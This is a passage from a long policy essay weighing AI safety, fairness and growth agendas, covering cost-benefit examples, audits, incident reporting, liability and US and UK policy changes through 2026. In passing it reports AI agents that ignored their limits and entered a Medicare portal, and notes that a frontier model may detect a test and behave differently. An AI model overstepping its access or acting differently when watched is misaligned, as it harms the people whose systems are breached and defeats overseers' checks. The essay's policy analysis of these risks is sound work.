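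A ranking of harms is also a poor guide to spending. Suppose that £5 million a year would pay for either audits that halve the wrongful refusals or model testing that cuts the chance of the attack by a tenth. The audits would save £15 million. If the chance of the attack is 1 in 1,000, the testing would save £10 million on average, so the audits are better value even though the attack is the larger expected harm. Both would save more than they cost, so a government with £10 million should fund both. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the testing would save only £1 million on average, and ministers should drop it.

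All this arithmetic depends on a probability that Loi and colleagues would call a personal judgment, and ten years without an attack would barely help the two ministers find out who was right about it. If the true chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000 a year, the probability of a decade without one is 99.0%. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, that probability is 99.9%.

Defenders of the method can reply that a government has to set a budget anyway, and that a government that spends nothing on testing is also making an assumption about the odds. In the example, testing pays for itself if the yearly chance is above 1 in 2,000. Officials only need to agree on whether it is, which may be easier than agreeing on an exact figure. They can also learn from smaller failures, which are more common than disasters. Qinghua Lu, a member of the UN panel, points to aviation and medicine, where people learned to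 manage high risks partly by reporting incidents.

This reply works only if officials ask for evidence that the mechanism is real before they multiply a disaster's probability by its harm, because anyone can imagine a disaster large enough to justify any budget. The incidents of 2026 provide that evidence for cyberattacks and for agents that ignore their limits. They do not show how likely a catastrophe is, and a minister who cites them for a probability is guessing.

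### Who is responsible, and what they need

Most safety regulators oversee products in use. A medicines agency can assess diagnostic software, and a transport authority can inspect a self-driving car. But the agent that entered the Medicare portal was an internal system doing research, which no customer had bought. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed in the United States so far would not cover such events. The EU's duties on systemic risk have narrowed this gap since 2023.

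The practical requirements strengthen the case for a specialised body. A team that checks whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen needs virologists as well as engineers. It also needs secure storage for the results, since a successful test may produce instructions for a weapon, and access to the model. Green (2026) noted in *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* that Claude Mythos was still unreleased when Anthropic published the HAWK attack. A government agency without an arrangement with the company could not have tested the model.

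However, a specialised body does not have to be new. The US agencies that responded to the cryptographic discoveries included the National Security Agency, which has employed codebreakers for decades. The case for a new institution is stronger when the risk is loss of control over AI, because no older agency has comparable experience with it.

A new institution can't do much if companies don't have to tell it anything. Australia had an AI Safety Institute in September, but news of the breach took nine days to reach it from another part of the same government. The country now plans AI safety legislation for 2027. Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to judge a body that works on dangerous material. Hiscott and colleagues describe a White House framework for evaluating frontier models that the government has decided not to publish. Some of that secrecy may be necessary, but it prevents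 the public from checking what the evaluators look for or whether they act on what they find.

### How far existing law reaches biased AI

Supporters of specialisation can point out that most rich democracies already deal with discrimination through equality laws, data protection laws and specialist regulators. These laws apply whether a person or a program makes the decision. In 2023 iTutorGroup, a tutoring company, agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a claim by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission that its software rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The case came to light because a rejected applicant applied again with a later date of birth and got an interview. Most applicants would not think to try this, and it would reveal little about a tool that infers age from dozens of other details.

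British public bodies must consider equality in advance, so the law depends less on such luck. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had not done enough to check its facial recognition software for racial or sex bias. The claimant did not have to prove that the software was biased.

EU data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation might try to avoid the rule by having an employee approve each result. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in 2023 by ruling that a credit agency's automated score is itself a decision if lenders rely heavily on it.

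The remedies often come late. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. The data protection regulator fined the authority €2.75 million in December 2021 for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data, eleven months after the government had resigned over the scandal.

Some harms also fall outside these laws. Software that wrongly refuses benefit claims at the same rate in every group does not discriminate against anyone, so an equality regulator may have no case. Enforcement can weaken even when the law stays the same. In April 2025 President Trump told US agencies to give low priority to cases about practices that have unequal effects without discriminatory intent, which are the cases where the four-fifths rule is most useful. Rejected applicants can still sue, but they have to find the evidence and pay for lawyers.

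So existing law covers a good deal of AI decision-making, but it has much less effect unless somebody detects the problem. To do that routinely, an equality regulator needs staff who can test software and the power to demand access to it, much as a safety institute does. The argument for specialisation therefore supports equipping the regulator as well as the safety institute. Equipping the regulator matters more as employers build hiring tools on the same general-purpose models that the institute examines. If only the institute can test a model before release and its remit excludes bias, no public body will check that model for discrimination until employers are already using it.

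## The case that safety and fairness need the same policies

Equality regulators and safety institutes need similar skills and powers. Some researchers conclude from such overlaps that safety and fairness are not rival agendas. They argue that biased software and dangerous frontier models fail for the same reasons, so governments can use the same rules for both.

### Shared causes

In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan (2023) argue that present harms and extinction risk have the same causes. They say that developers do not know how to make AI systems reliably behave as intended, and that competition and weak accountability push organisations to use such systems without enough checks. For example, Microsoft rushed out its Bing chatbot, which then threatened users. In the Dutch childcare benefit scandal, the tax authority had replaced human judgment with software in the name of efficiency.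 Brauner and Chan were replying to critics of a one-sentence statement they had helped to write, which called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. More than 100 AI professors and others signed it in May 2023.

Their best example of unintended behaviour comes from health care. A health system wanted to give extra care to the patients who needed it most, and its software used past spending as a stand-in for need. Less money had been spent on Black patients, so the software underestimated how ill they were.

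Safety researchers worry about the same mistake. Valenzuela and Harding (2024), in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, describe a proof by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell about systems that maximise a score which omits some of what their owner cares about. Under mild assumptions, such a system will eventually leave its owner arbitrarily badly off, because it takes resources from whatever the score omits. For example, a benefits office might spend 50 staff hours a day looking for fraud and 50 checking refusals. If software sets the rota and is scored only on fraud found, it will move all 100 hours to fraud. Hadfield-Menell pointed out that the omitted items can be other people's interests. Groups that designers ignore then end up worse off than before, rather than just missing out on the gains. Others at the workshop doubted how well the proof fits real systems, since it assumes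 that the things people care about are independent of one another.

Opacity is another shared problem. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) found that ethics researchers study explanations that a rejected applicant could act on, while safety researchers examine the internal workings of models to monitor and control them.

But some discrimination has none of these causes. If the US equality regulator was right about iTutorGroup, the company's hiring software rejected older applicants because it was instructed to. In that case the software was neither opaque nor out of control, and better methods for making AI follow instructions would not have helped those applicants.

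### Attempts to reconcile the two camps

The dispute predates the 2023 pause letter. Baum (2016) quoted Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, who called superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, argued that the supposed disconnect was a mistake. They said that policies and partnerships formed around today's problems could shape long-term outcomes, and that people working on those problems could use forecasts from those focused on the long term. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, objected to the labels themselves. They argued that how capable a system is, what it affects, and how certain and how extreme the effect would be are separate questions, and that knowing when an issue will arise doesn't answer any of them.

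*Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) recommends ordinary risk management. A chemical company plans both for a spill next week and for the day its business model becomes untenable, and its board doesn't see the two plans as conflicting. Officials could likewise place each AI risk on a grid of likelihood and impact, then decide whether to tolerate it, reduce it, transfer it or stop the activity that causes it.

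Sætra and Danaher doubted that the fiercest critics would fill in such a grid, because choosing which risks to list is itself political. They saw a slim chance of a more limited agreement, which Stix and Maas had suggested, on matters such as algorithm audits and bans on military AI. Lawyers call it an incompletely theorised agreement when each side supports the same rule for its own reasons. This works only for specific rules, because a joint endorsement of "responsible AI" doesn't require any company to change what it does.

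Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson made the political question the title of their 2023 article in *Science*, "AI safety on whose terms?" At the November 2023 Stanford workshop that Valenzuela and Harding describe, Lazar argued that setting a goal such as safety takes both deep technical work and an equally good understanding of incentives and power. Marie-Therese Png, then at Oxford, added that power shapes what people count as a risk, and that risk assessments often leave out people in the Global South.

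A later approach was to show that safety research had always been broader than its reputation suggested. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and sorted the risks they addressed into eight types. The most common was error caused by noisy or unusual data, and the least common was undesirable behaviour, which included the few papers on existential risk. However, their search terms included "robust", which engineers use for any method that copes with bad data, and they left out the online forums where much of the discussion of existential risk takes place. The review shows that many engineers work on everyday safety, but it gives little evidence of what ministers or safety institutes mean by "safety".

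These appeals have not brought the camps much closer. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) analysed 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp. But the camps overlap somewhat, since 51% of authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh asked how often papers engage with the other field's ideas. They used an AI model to classify 3,536 papers and checked 272 of the results themselves. Only 59 papers tried to combine the two fields' concerns, while 72 set them side by side and 32 attacked the other field. They labeled the other 95.4% disengaged. They describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but their method also applies the label to a paper on noisy images whose authors had no reason to mention discrimination.

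### Accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, challenges the distinction between present and severe harm more directly. Most accounts of existential risk describe a decisive event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) proposes a second route, in which smaller harms from many AI systems build up in different parts of society, spread between them and make one another worse. Institutions gradually lose their ability to recover, until a shock they could once have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse.

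In Kasirzadeh's illustrative scenario, set in 2040, fake content has polluted public debate, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust official information riot, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

If this is right, wrongly refusing a family benefits harms both the family and the trust that a government needs in an emergency. In the earlier example, an attack on the power grid would cost £100 billion and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, so its expected cost is £100 million a year. If distrust left by software scandals made the attack 10% more damaging, the expected cost would rise to £110 million. When valuing audits of benefits software, ministers would then have to count part of that extra £10 million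 as a saving, along with the money the audits save claimants directly. A safety unit that monitors only large disasters would miss this saving.

Nobody has measured that 10%, and the scenario is a thought experiment. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out, and replies that today's world is far more interconnected, as the spread of Covid-19 showed. But that interconnected world also recovered from the pandemic. In the scenario, a huge cyberattack still starts the collapse, so a government that accepts it still needs frontier safety work. Kasirzadeh leaves open where the critical thresholds lie and accepts that not all social harms have existential implications. The theory therefore gives ministers a reason to take present harms more seriously, but they can't yet use it to tell which ones endanger society as a whole. A family without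 money for food also has a claim on the government whether or not its case contributes to a collapse.

### Audits and incident reports

An independent audit can protect people from both kinds of system, but the auditor has to work differently for each. Suppose the benefits agency in the earlier example refuses 100,000 of its 2 million claims a year, 10,000 of them wrongly. An auditor who rechecks 1,000 claims at random will find about five wrongful refusals, too few to compare groups. An auditor who rechecks 1,000 random refusals will find about 100, enough to reveal a large gap in error rates between, say, single parents and couples. To do this, the auditor needs the case files and the right to choose the sample.

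An auditor of a frontier model has no records of past catastrophes to sample, so they have to try to make the model do something dangerous, perhaps with its safeguards switched off, and inspect the developer's security. Unlike ordinary benefits software, the model may also detect the test and behave differently.

Safety auditors and fairness auditors both have to show that their tests measure what they are meant to measure. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that, in each field, about three quarters of the papers that engaged with the other field addressed this problem. A tool that seems to detect whether a model believes a statement may instead be reacting to the word "not". A bias test can mislead in the same way if nobody has defined what it measures. Researchers who solve this problem for one kind of audit may therefore help with the other.

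Incident reporting helps when nobody can see the whole pattern. If the 10,000 wrongful refusals fall evenly across 400 offices, each office makes about one a fortnight, and its manager has little reason to suspect the software. A national register would show the total. Frontier incidents are rarer, and a single one can reveal a new kind of failure. Under a legal deadline of a few days, OpenAI would have had to tell Australia about the Medicare breach weeks earlier.

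The duty to report should fall on different people for incidents involving AI agents and for wrongful benefit refusals. A developer has its agent's logs, so the law can require it to report incidents. A benefits agency often does not know that it has refused someone wrongly, so its register will miss many cases unless claimants, advice charities and tribunals can add to it.

### Whistleblowers and liability

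In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the Dutch tax authority, wrote an internal memo advising the authority to compensate parents it had wronged. The authority did not follow her advice, and the memo became public only in 2020. The scandal might have come out sooner if she had had a protected way to report it to parliament or a regulator.

If no law forbids releasing a model that failed a weapons test, a statute that protects only reports of lawbreaking will not protect an engineer at a frontier developer who reveals the failure. Current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained about this gap in an open letter in June 2024. Lawmakers could close it by protecting anyone who reports a serious danger in good faith, which would also cover a caseworker who sees lawful software doing harm. The caseworker could reasonably go to a newspaper, but an engineer with details of how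 to make a pathogen should go to an official with security clearance.

Sætra and Danaher note that liability both compensates people and deters risky behaviour. For benefits software, it compensates better than it deters. A claimant can prove a loss of £3,000. That is too little to justify most lawsuits, but 10,000 such claimants could together seek £30 million. Liability deters less because taxpayers, rather than the officials who chose the software, pay the damages.

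For a frontier model, liability may neither deter the developer enough nor fully compensate victims. Suppose a developer with £10 billion in assets has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing £100 billion in damage. The expected damage is £100 million a year, but the company can't pay more than it owns, so its expected loss is at most £10 million a year. On financial grounds alone, it has no reason to spend more than that on prevention, and its victims would recover at most a tenth of their losses. Compulsory insurance would help only up to the amount that insurers agree to cover. For harms on this scale, a government needs rules that apply before the damage occurs.

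### Where one design cannot serve both

Regulators often identify frontier models by the computing power used to train them, because a developer can estimate it before anyone knows what the model can do. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A simple statistical model trained on 2 million benefit claims, with 100 details about each, might need a trillion operations for 1,000 passes through the data, which is one ten-trillionth of that threshold. Brauner and Chan want governments to monitor large uses of computing power, but this would miss benefits software like the Dutch system they cite.

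Lawmakers can instead regulate AI by what people use it for, such as hiring or welfare. That would cover the benefits software but not the agent that entered the Medicare portal, because the agent was an internal research system. Sætra and Danaher likewise think the area of use is not enough to identify every AI risk. A law meant to cover both kinds of harm therefore needs both tests and should apply to any system that meets either.

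Rules on secrecy also have to differ between weapons tests and discrimination audits. If a safety institute publishes the prompts that led a model to explain how to make a nerve agent, attackers can use them. Weapons tests should therefore be confidential by default, though members of parliament with security clearance could check whether officials acted on the results. If an equality regulator keeps its findings secret, rejected applicants may never learn that they have a case, so discrimination audits should be public by default, with personal data removed.

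Safeguards for one purpose can also undermine the other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite research showing that methods to reduce toxic language can bias a model's predictions against marginalised groups. A safety institute that tests only for toxicity would record an improvement and miss the bias. Roytburg and Miller propose benchmarks that a model passes only if it both resists attempts to bypass its safeguards and treats groups fairly, which would at least expose such trade-offs.

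Kasirzadeh, too, wants more than one kind of institution. Central control and international monitoring would address decisive risks, much as with nuclear weapons, while a network of bodies that monitor their own sectors and share their findings would address accumulative risks.

### Objections from both camps

Fairness advocates fear that a joint agenda will absorb theirs. Chen draws on research about American prisons showing how appeals to "safety" turned demands for structural change into administrative projects. In AI policy, campaigners who ask whether a welfare office should use fraud software at all might receive a safety checklist for it instead. Sætra and Danaher report that the linguist Emily Bender has said people worried about extinction are "not natural allies" of those working on present harms.

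Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's data give this fear some support. Papers that engaged with the other field mentioned discrimination as a risk more often than disengaged papers did, but 18% to 25% of them worked on methods to make systems fairer, compared with 30% of disengaged papers. These differences were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, so they are only weak evidence that researchers mention discrimination more than they address it.

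Safety advocates worry about losing focus. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) considers a definition under which any research that aims to reduce harm from AI counts as safety research. A safety institute that adopted it would have no grounds to refuse any such work, and its specialists in biological weapons might end up working on chatbots that give bad tax advice. Roytburg and Miller report a related complaint, that engineers find it hard to turn calls for justice or inclusion into changes to a model. In Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's sample, none of the 59 papers that joined the two fields dealt with making models robust against attack, compared with a fifth of the disengaged papers. Researchers who combine the fields tend to write about values and governance rather than engineering.

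Both objections are stronger against a merged institution than against shared legal powers. Parliament can give an equality regulator and a safety institute the same right to inspect software, and can protect whistleblowers who go to either, while keeping the two bodies' budgets and mandates separate. Neither body could then use the other's money or claim that the other's work had fulfilled its own duties.

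## The case for putting growth and national competitiveness first

People who put growth first doubt that equality regulators and safety institutes are worth the money they cost and the time they take from the companies they inspect. They want a national strategy to lead with adoption, investment and sovereignty, and they expect officials to show that a safety or fairness rule saves more than it costs. The US government has taken this view since January 2025, and Britain has taken a milder version of it.

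### What delay costs

Delaying a useful tool can lead to deaths. Suppose that software for reading scans would save 1,000 people a year, and a regulator wants another year of tests. A defective version would kill 3,000 people before hospitals withdrew it, but the tests would catch the defect. If the chance of a defect is 10%, releasing the software now would on average save 900 lives and cause 300 deaths, so the extra tests do more harm than good. The tests are justified only if the chance of a defect is above 25%. Officials may insist on them even when the chance is lower, because newspapers can name the people killed by a defective tool but not those who died waiting for a good one.

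Some of the benefits have already arrived. Liz Kendall, the UK technology secretary, writes in the one-year review of the government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) that the National Health Service is using AI to halve treatment time for stroke patients. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) argues that the bottleneck is now slow adoption, particularly in large organisations and sectors such as health care, rather than a shortage of models. It calls for a "try-first" culture, with regulatory sandboxes in which companies can quickly test products with a regulator's help.

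If AI eventually adds 5% to the output of a country that produces £3 trillion a year, the gain is £150 billion a year. Each week that rules delay adoption across the economy would then cost about £2.9 billion, nearly a hundred times the £30 million a year that claimants lost in the earlier benefits example. But an audit of benefits software delays only that software. The calculation is a reason to avoid rules that slow every firm, such as a licence for all uses of AI, but a poor reason to oppose targeted rules.

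The scan example also depends on hospitals being able to withdraw a bad tool. Nobody can recall an engineered virus or the stolen files of a dangerous model, so the argument is weaker as a case against testing for severe risks.

### Early rules and small firms

US vice-president JD Vance argued against early regulation at the Paris AI summit on 11 February 2025. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He said excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off, and restricting AI would unfairly help the companies that already dominate it. He complained that EU data protection law leaves smaller firms with endless compliance costs or the risk of massive fines, and that some simply block European users.

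His point about dominant companies holds because many compliance costs are fixed. An audit that costs £200,000 takes 20% of the revenue of a firm that earns £1 million, but 0.002% of the revenue of one that earns £10 billion. The objection is stronger against fairness audits, which a small maker of hiring software might have to buy, than against frontier rules that apply only to developers who can afford enormous training runs. Lawmakers can exempt small firms, but applicants rejected by those firms' tools would then have less protection.

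The free-market R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised Vance's speech for rejecting the precautionary principle, under which a government may restrict a technology before anyone has proved it harmful. The institute prefers "permissionless innovation", which lets companies launch products without prior approval. One argument for this approach is that legislators are bad at predicting which harms will matter. For example, the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act had no specific duties for general-purpose models, and legislators had to add them later. But this example supports rules that officials can update quickly as much as it supports having no rules.

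### Foreign suppliers and China

A country that buys all its AI abroad can lose access to it, or have to pay more, because of a decision in another capital. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* of January 2025 opened with a warning that Britain "risks falling behind" the United States and China. Ministers have since set up a Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million to support British AI companies. Their ambitions have limits. On data centres, Kendall has said that "we shouldn't try to outrun the US or China", according to The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?*

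Governments that put competitiveness first can also work against one another. The White House wants America's allies to build on American technology, and plans to export chips, models, software and standards as a package. A British minister who puts Britain first by trying to depend less on foreign suppliers would be at odds with an American official who puts America first by trying to keep Britain as a customer.

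The American version of the argument centers on rivalry with China. The White House describes AI as a race whose winner will set global standards and gain economic and military advantages. *America First AI Agenda*, published by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, warns that the Chinese Communist Party could dominate the century if heavy regulation weakens American leadership. If a rival's lead would be dangerous enough, a government might reasonably accept more risk at home to prevent it.

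The competitiveness argument works only against rules that slow the most advanced developers. Auditing tenant-screening software for bias, for example, does not delay the training of a frontier model. Rivalry is also a reason for some safety work, such as protecting models from theft, because a country whose model is stolen loses much of its lead. The White House expects adversaries to soon have models with the same dangers as American frontier models, and wants the government to test for those dangers.

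### What the US government changed

President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government and told federal agencies to guard against discrimination. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, which weakened both the safety and the equity agendas. Brookings, a think tank, quotes him as saying that Biden's focus on equity had established "toxic diversity, equity, and inclusion ideology".

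Vance was less dismissive of safety in Paris than his opening lines suggested. He conceded that his approach did not mean all safety concerns "go out the window" (Hodges, 2025, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*). The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, took a similar approach in June when he turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". Yet the centre kept its voluntary agreements with developers and continued testing advanced models. The department told it to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons, and to resist unnecessary foreign regulation of American technology.

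Carvao (2025) saw the renaming as a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the institute's core mission continuing under another name. MacKenzie is right that the work on weapons and cyberattacks continued, but Carvao's reading fits loss of control better, because the Commerce Department did not list it. In June 2025 a sceptical official could have said that nobody had demonstrated loss of control, though that would be harder to say after the break-ins of 2026.

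The Action Plan of July 2025 contains the clearest attack on fairness work. In it, the White House told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, to revise its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and reducing risks from AI, to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". Taken literally, this would remove a passage that asks organisations to prioritise workforce diversity when they manage AI risks, but would keep the 2023 framework's coverage of "harmful bias", which the White House did not mention.

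Officials were also to review Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigations begun under Biden, along with all the commission's final orders and settlements, and to seek changes to any that "unduly burden AI innovation". The FTC protects consumers, and its settlements include one with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over facial recognition.

The same plan went further than voluntary testing on severe risks. It proposed a military-led research programme on understanding and controlling AI systems, because unpredictable models are hard to use in defence. Although the government was hostile to "onerous regulation", it also proposed a binding rule because it feared an engineered pathogen. Federally funded laboratories could buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers, and the government would enforce this rather than rely on voluntary promises.

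In the same month, Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order on federal purchasing. Agencies may buy only language models whose developers follow two principles: models must give truthful answers and indicate uncertainty, and they must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). FedScoop, a news site on government technology, reported that a senior official called DEI the "main" target. If an agency cancels a contract because a vendor broke these terms and failed to fix the problem, the vendor pays for the model's removal. The order gives suppliers a new rule to comply with, which is odd for a policy built on deregulation.

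### State laws and a new task force

In December 2025, Trump argued in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that 50 different sets of state rules burden companies, especially start-ups. He told the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the commerce secretary to list the most onerous ones. States with laws on the list could lose some federal broadband money. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so he also asked his advisers to draft legislation for Congress that would override conflicting state laws.

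The only state law Trump singled out was a Colorado ban on "algorithmic discrimination". But the commerce secretary also had to look for laws that unconstitutionally force developers to disclose information, and the White House could use that test against state laws on frontier safety. Trump told his advisers to leave alone state laws on child safety and on a state's own purchase and use of AI. A state could therefore still require a bias audit of its own benefits software, even if Congress stopped it from requiring one from private landlords.

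On 4 October 2026, President Trump changed who would lead the work by announcing a "Super Intelligence Force", the week after he met the heads of the largest AI companies (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the FTC head the group (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). The 2025 plan had presented the FTC mainly as a possible obstacle to innovation. Trump said the group would also approach consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

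The aim is still American leadership, although Trump also promised to protect American lives. *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (The News International, 2026) pointed out that he did not specify the group's powers or who would oversee it. The appointments suggest more interest in security and consumer protection, but they give no sign of a return to work on bias.

| Step | Work on bias | Frontier safety | Security testing |
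|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order revoked, January 2025 | Cut | Cut: developers no longer had to report tests | Institute continued |
| Safety institute renamed, June 2025 | Not among its listed tasks | Narrowed to "demonstrable risks" | Kept |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Cut: NIST framework and FTC cases | Research on control proposed | Expanded |
| "Woke AI" order, July 2025 | Discouraged in models that agencies buy | Little effect | Exceptions allowed |
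| Order on state laws, December 2025 | Targeted | Disclosure laws at risk | Little effect |
| Task force, October 2026 | No stated role | Powers unspecified | Intelligence chief in charge |

This record only partly supports the displacement claim. The White House cut fairness work because it objected to that work, not to free money or staff for frontier safety. But its definition of risk did narrow as critics had feared. It can't defend the result as a division of labour, because it was telling other agencies to do less about discrimination while CAISI concentrated on weapons and cyberattacks.

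### Two meanings of bias

The Trump administration and fairness researchers both say they oppose biased AI, but they define bias differently. Trump calls a model biased when ideology has distorted its answers, while researchers usually mean that a system treats groups unequally without good reason. The hiring tool that shortlisted 300 men and 200 women may well be biased in the researchers' sense, although its output isn't political. A chatbot that gives every user the same partisan answer treats them all alike but is biased in Trump's sense.

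The two meanings of bias sometimes overlap. Trump's purchasing order cites a model that refused to produce images celebrating white people's achievements but did so for people of other races, which a fairness researcher should also count as unequal treatment. It also cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings, which it attributes to training that put diversity ahead of accuracy. Fairness researchers can accept that a clumsy correction for one bias may create another error.

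They disagree more seriously about unequal outcomes that nobody intended. American employment law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is intentional, from disparate impact, in which a neutral practice causes unjustified harm to a protected group. *SOURCE CODE*, an essay from the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy non-profit, calls this framework highly relevant to AI because software can produce unequal outcomes without using anyone's race or sex. Trump condemns intentional discrimination but has told agencies to give disparate impact a low priority.

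In the December order, Trump went further and argued that Colorado's law might force models to "produce false results" to avoid unequal effects. Whether fairness conflicts with truth depends on where the inequality comes from. Correcting the bias in the health-care software that underestimated how ill Black patients were also made it more accurate. But in the made-up reoffending example, 50 people in one group would reoffend and 20 in the other. Trump's objection has force there, because a law that required the tool to flag equal numbers from each group would make it exaggerate some risks or hide others.

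The argument that bias rules make software produce false output is weaker against a law that lets a company justify an unequal outcome. A shortlist is also a decision, not a factual claim like a picture of a pope, so an employer who drops an unnecessary requirement and then shortlists more women has not made the software's output false.

The purchasing order does not ban bias audits, and a vendor can meet part of it by disclosing the instructions and tests behind a model. But Trump listed "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts he objects to. A vendor who can't predict what a contracting officer will dislike may decide it is safer not to run fairness tests.

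### Britain's milder version

British ministers also want growth, but they describe safe and trusted AI as "a precondition for growth" and have given the AI Security Institute £240 million. The January 2026 review counts 38 of the Opportunities Action Plan's 50 actions as met. The government has designated five AI Growth Zones, where data centres get help with planning and energy, and credits them with £28.2 billion of investment and more than 15,000 jobs. AI now assists with a third of the health service's chest X-rays.

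These figures mostly measure promises kept and money attracted, and some of the investment might have come to Britain anyway. Progress has also been uneven. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) noted that the government had met only half of the recommendations on regulation. One unfinished item is an AI Growth Lab, a sandbox for products that current rules hold back.

The review does not mention bias or discrimination. It treats equity as a matter of who benefits, for example in plans for AI tutoring that could reach up to 450,000 disadvantaged pupils. Even if a tutor works well on average, officials will not know whether it works equally well for pupils with different dialects or disabilities unless someone tests for that. British ministers have not attacked fairness work as the White House has, but they have not visibly included it among their measures of success.

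### Distrust as a brake on growth

Supporters of fairness rules can answer that such rules help growth, because people avoid technology they don't trust. The White House itself lists distrust among the reasons for slow adoption. The America First Policy Institute rejects acceleration without guardrails and says wide adoption can't happen until AI is "worthy of the public's trust". In Britain, Kendall writes that the country will succeed only if people are confident the technology is safe.

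The Federation of American Scientists makes this argument at length. It cites a June 2025 Pew survey in which half of American adults felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. It also gives people's reasons for concern, such as a Michigan system for detecting unemployment benefit fraud that was wrong in 85% of the cases it flagged.

A rule that raises trust can increase the total value of an AI service even if it lowers the value of each use. Suppose 60% of patients accept a service, and an audit rule would raise that to 80% but take 5% off the value of each use. Total value would rise from 60 units to 76. If acceptance rose only to 62%, total value would fall to just under 59. The federation gives good reasons to expect some effect on trust, but a survey of feelings can't show which case is closer to reality. People who worry about AI may use it anyway, and fewer people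 may notice a fairness rule than a scandal.

Poorly implemented rules may also add cost without earning trust. The federation describes how California tried to list its agencies' high-risk automated systems through an email survey, then reported that it had none. New York required bias audits of hiring tools, but the audits lacked data because many employers had never recorded applicants' race or sex. Both failures support the growth-first complaint about paperwork. They also suggest that governments should pay for data and skilled staff before requiring audits.

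The Federation of American Scientists' own agenda of June 2026 tries to avoid these mistakes. The federation's *Source Code* (2026) summarises the agenda's ten proposals, which rely on four tools: government purchasing, public engagement, rules for particular sectors, and remedies. States would set conditions on the AI they buy, much as Trump has done for federal agencies, but to promote fairness and transparency. Schools would check tools for student safety before buying them. A federal pilot would give people affected by AI decisions a representative, modelled on patients' involvement in drug development.

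Other proposals cover pay-setting software, AI-written police reports and decisions in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Legal settlements with technology companies would finance "digital resilience funds". Data centre developers would sign agreements with local communities that include numerical targets and independent monitoring.

Few of these measures would slow a frontier developer, so the argument about China hardly applies to them. The federation acknowledges that its agenda leaves out frontier risks and market concentration. Its proposals would still take up agencies' and suppliers' time, and a minister focused on growth could reasonably ask for a pilot first. A pilot for the police reports might compare AI-written and officer-written accounts of the same incidents with body-camera video before any force buys the software.

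## Whether talk of catastrophe draws attention from present harms

Critics and defenders of safety agendas have argued about whether a focus on catastrophe displaces work on present harms far more than they have measured it. Of the ways this might happen, a shift in attention is the easiest to test, because researchers can show people warnings of catastrophe and then ask what worries them. Two political scientists did this and found that the warnings did not consistently lower concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. They studied newspaper readers, so their result does not show how parliaments or ministries respond.

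### Three experiments with headlines

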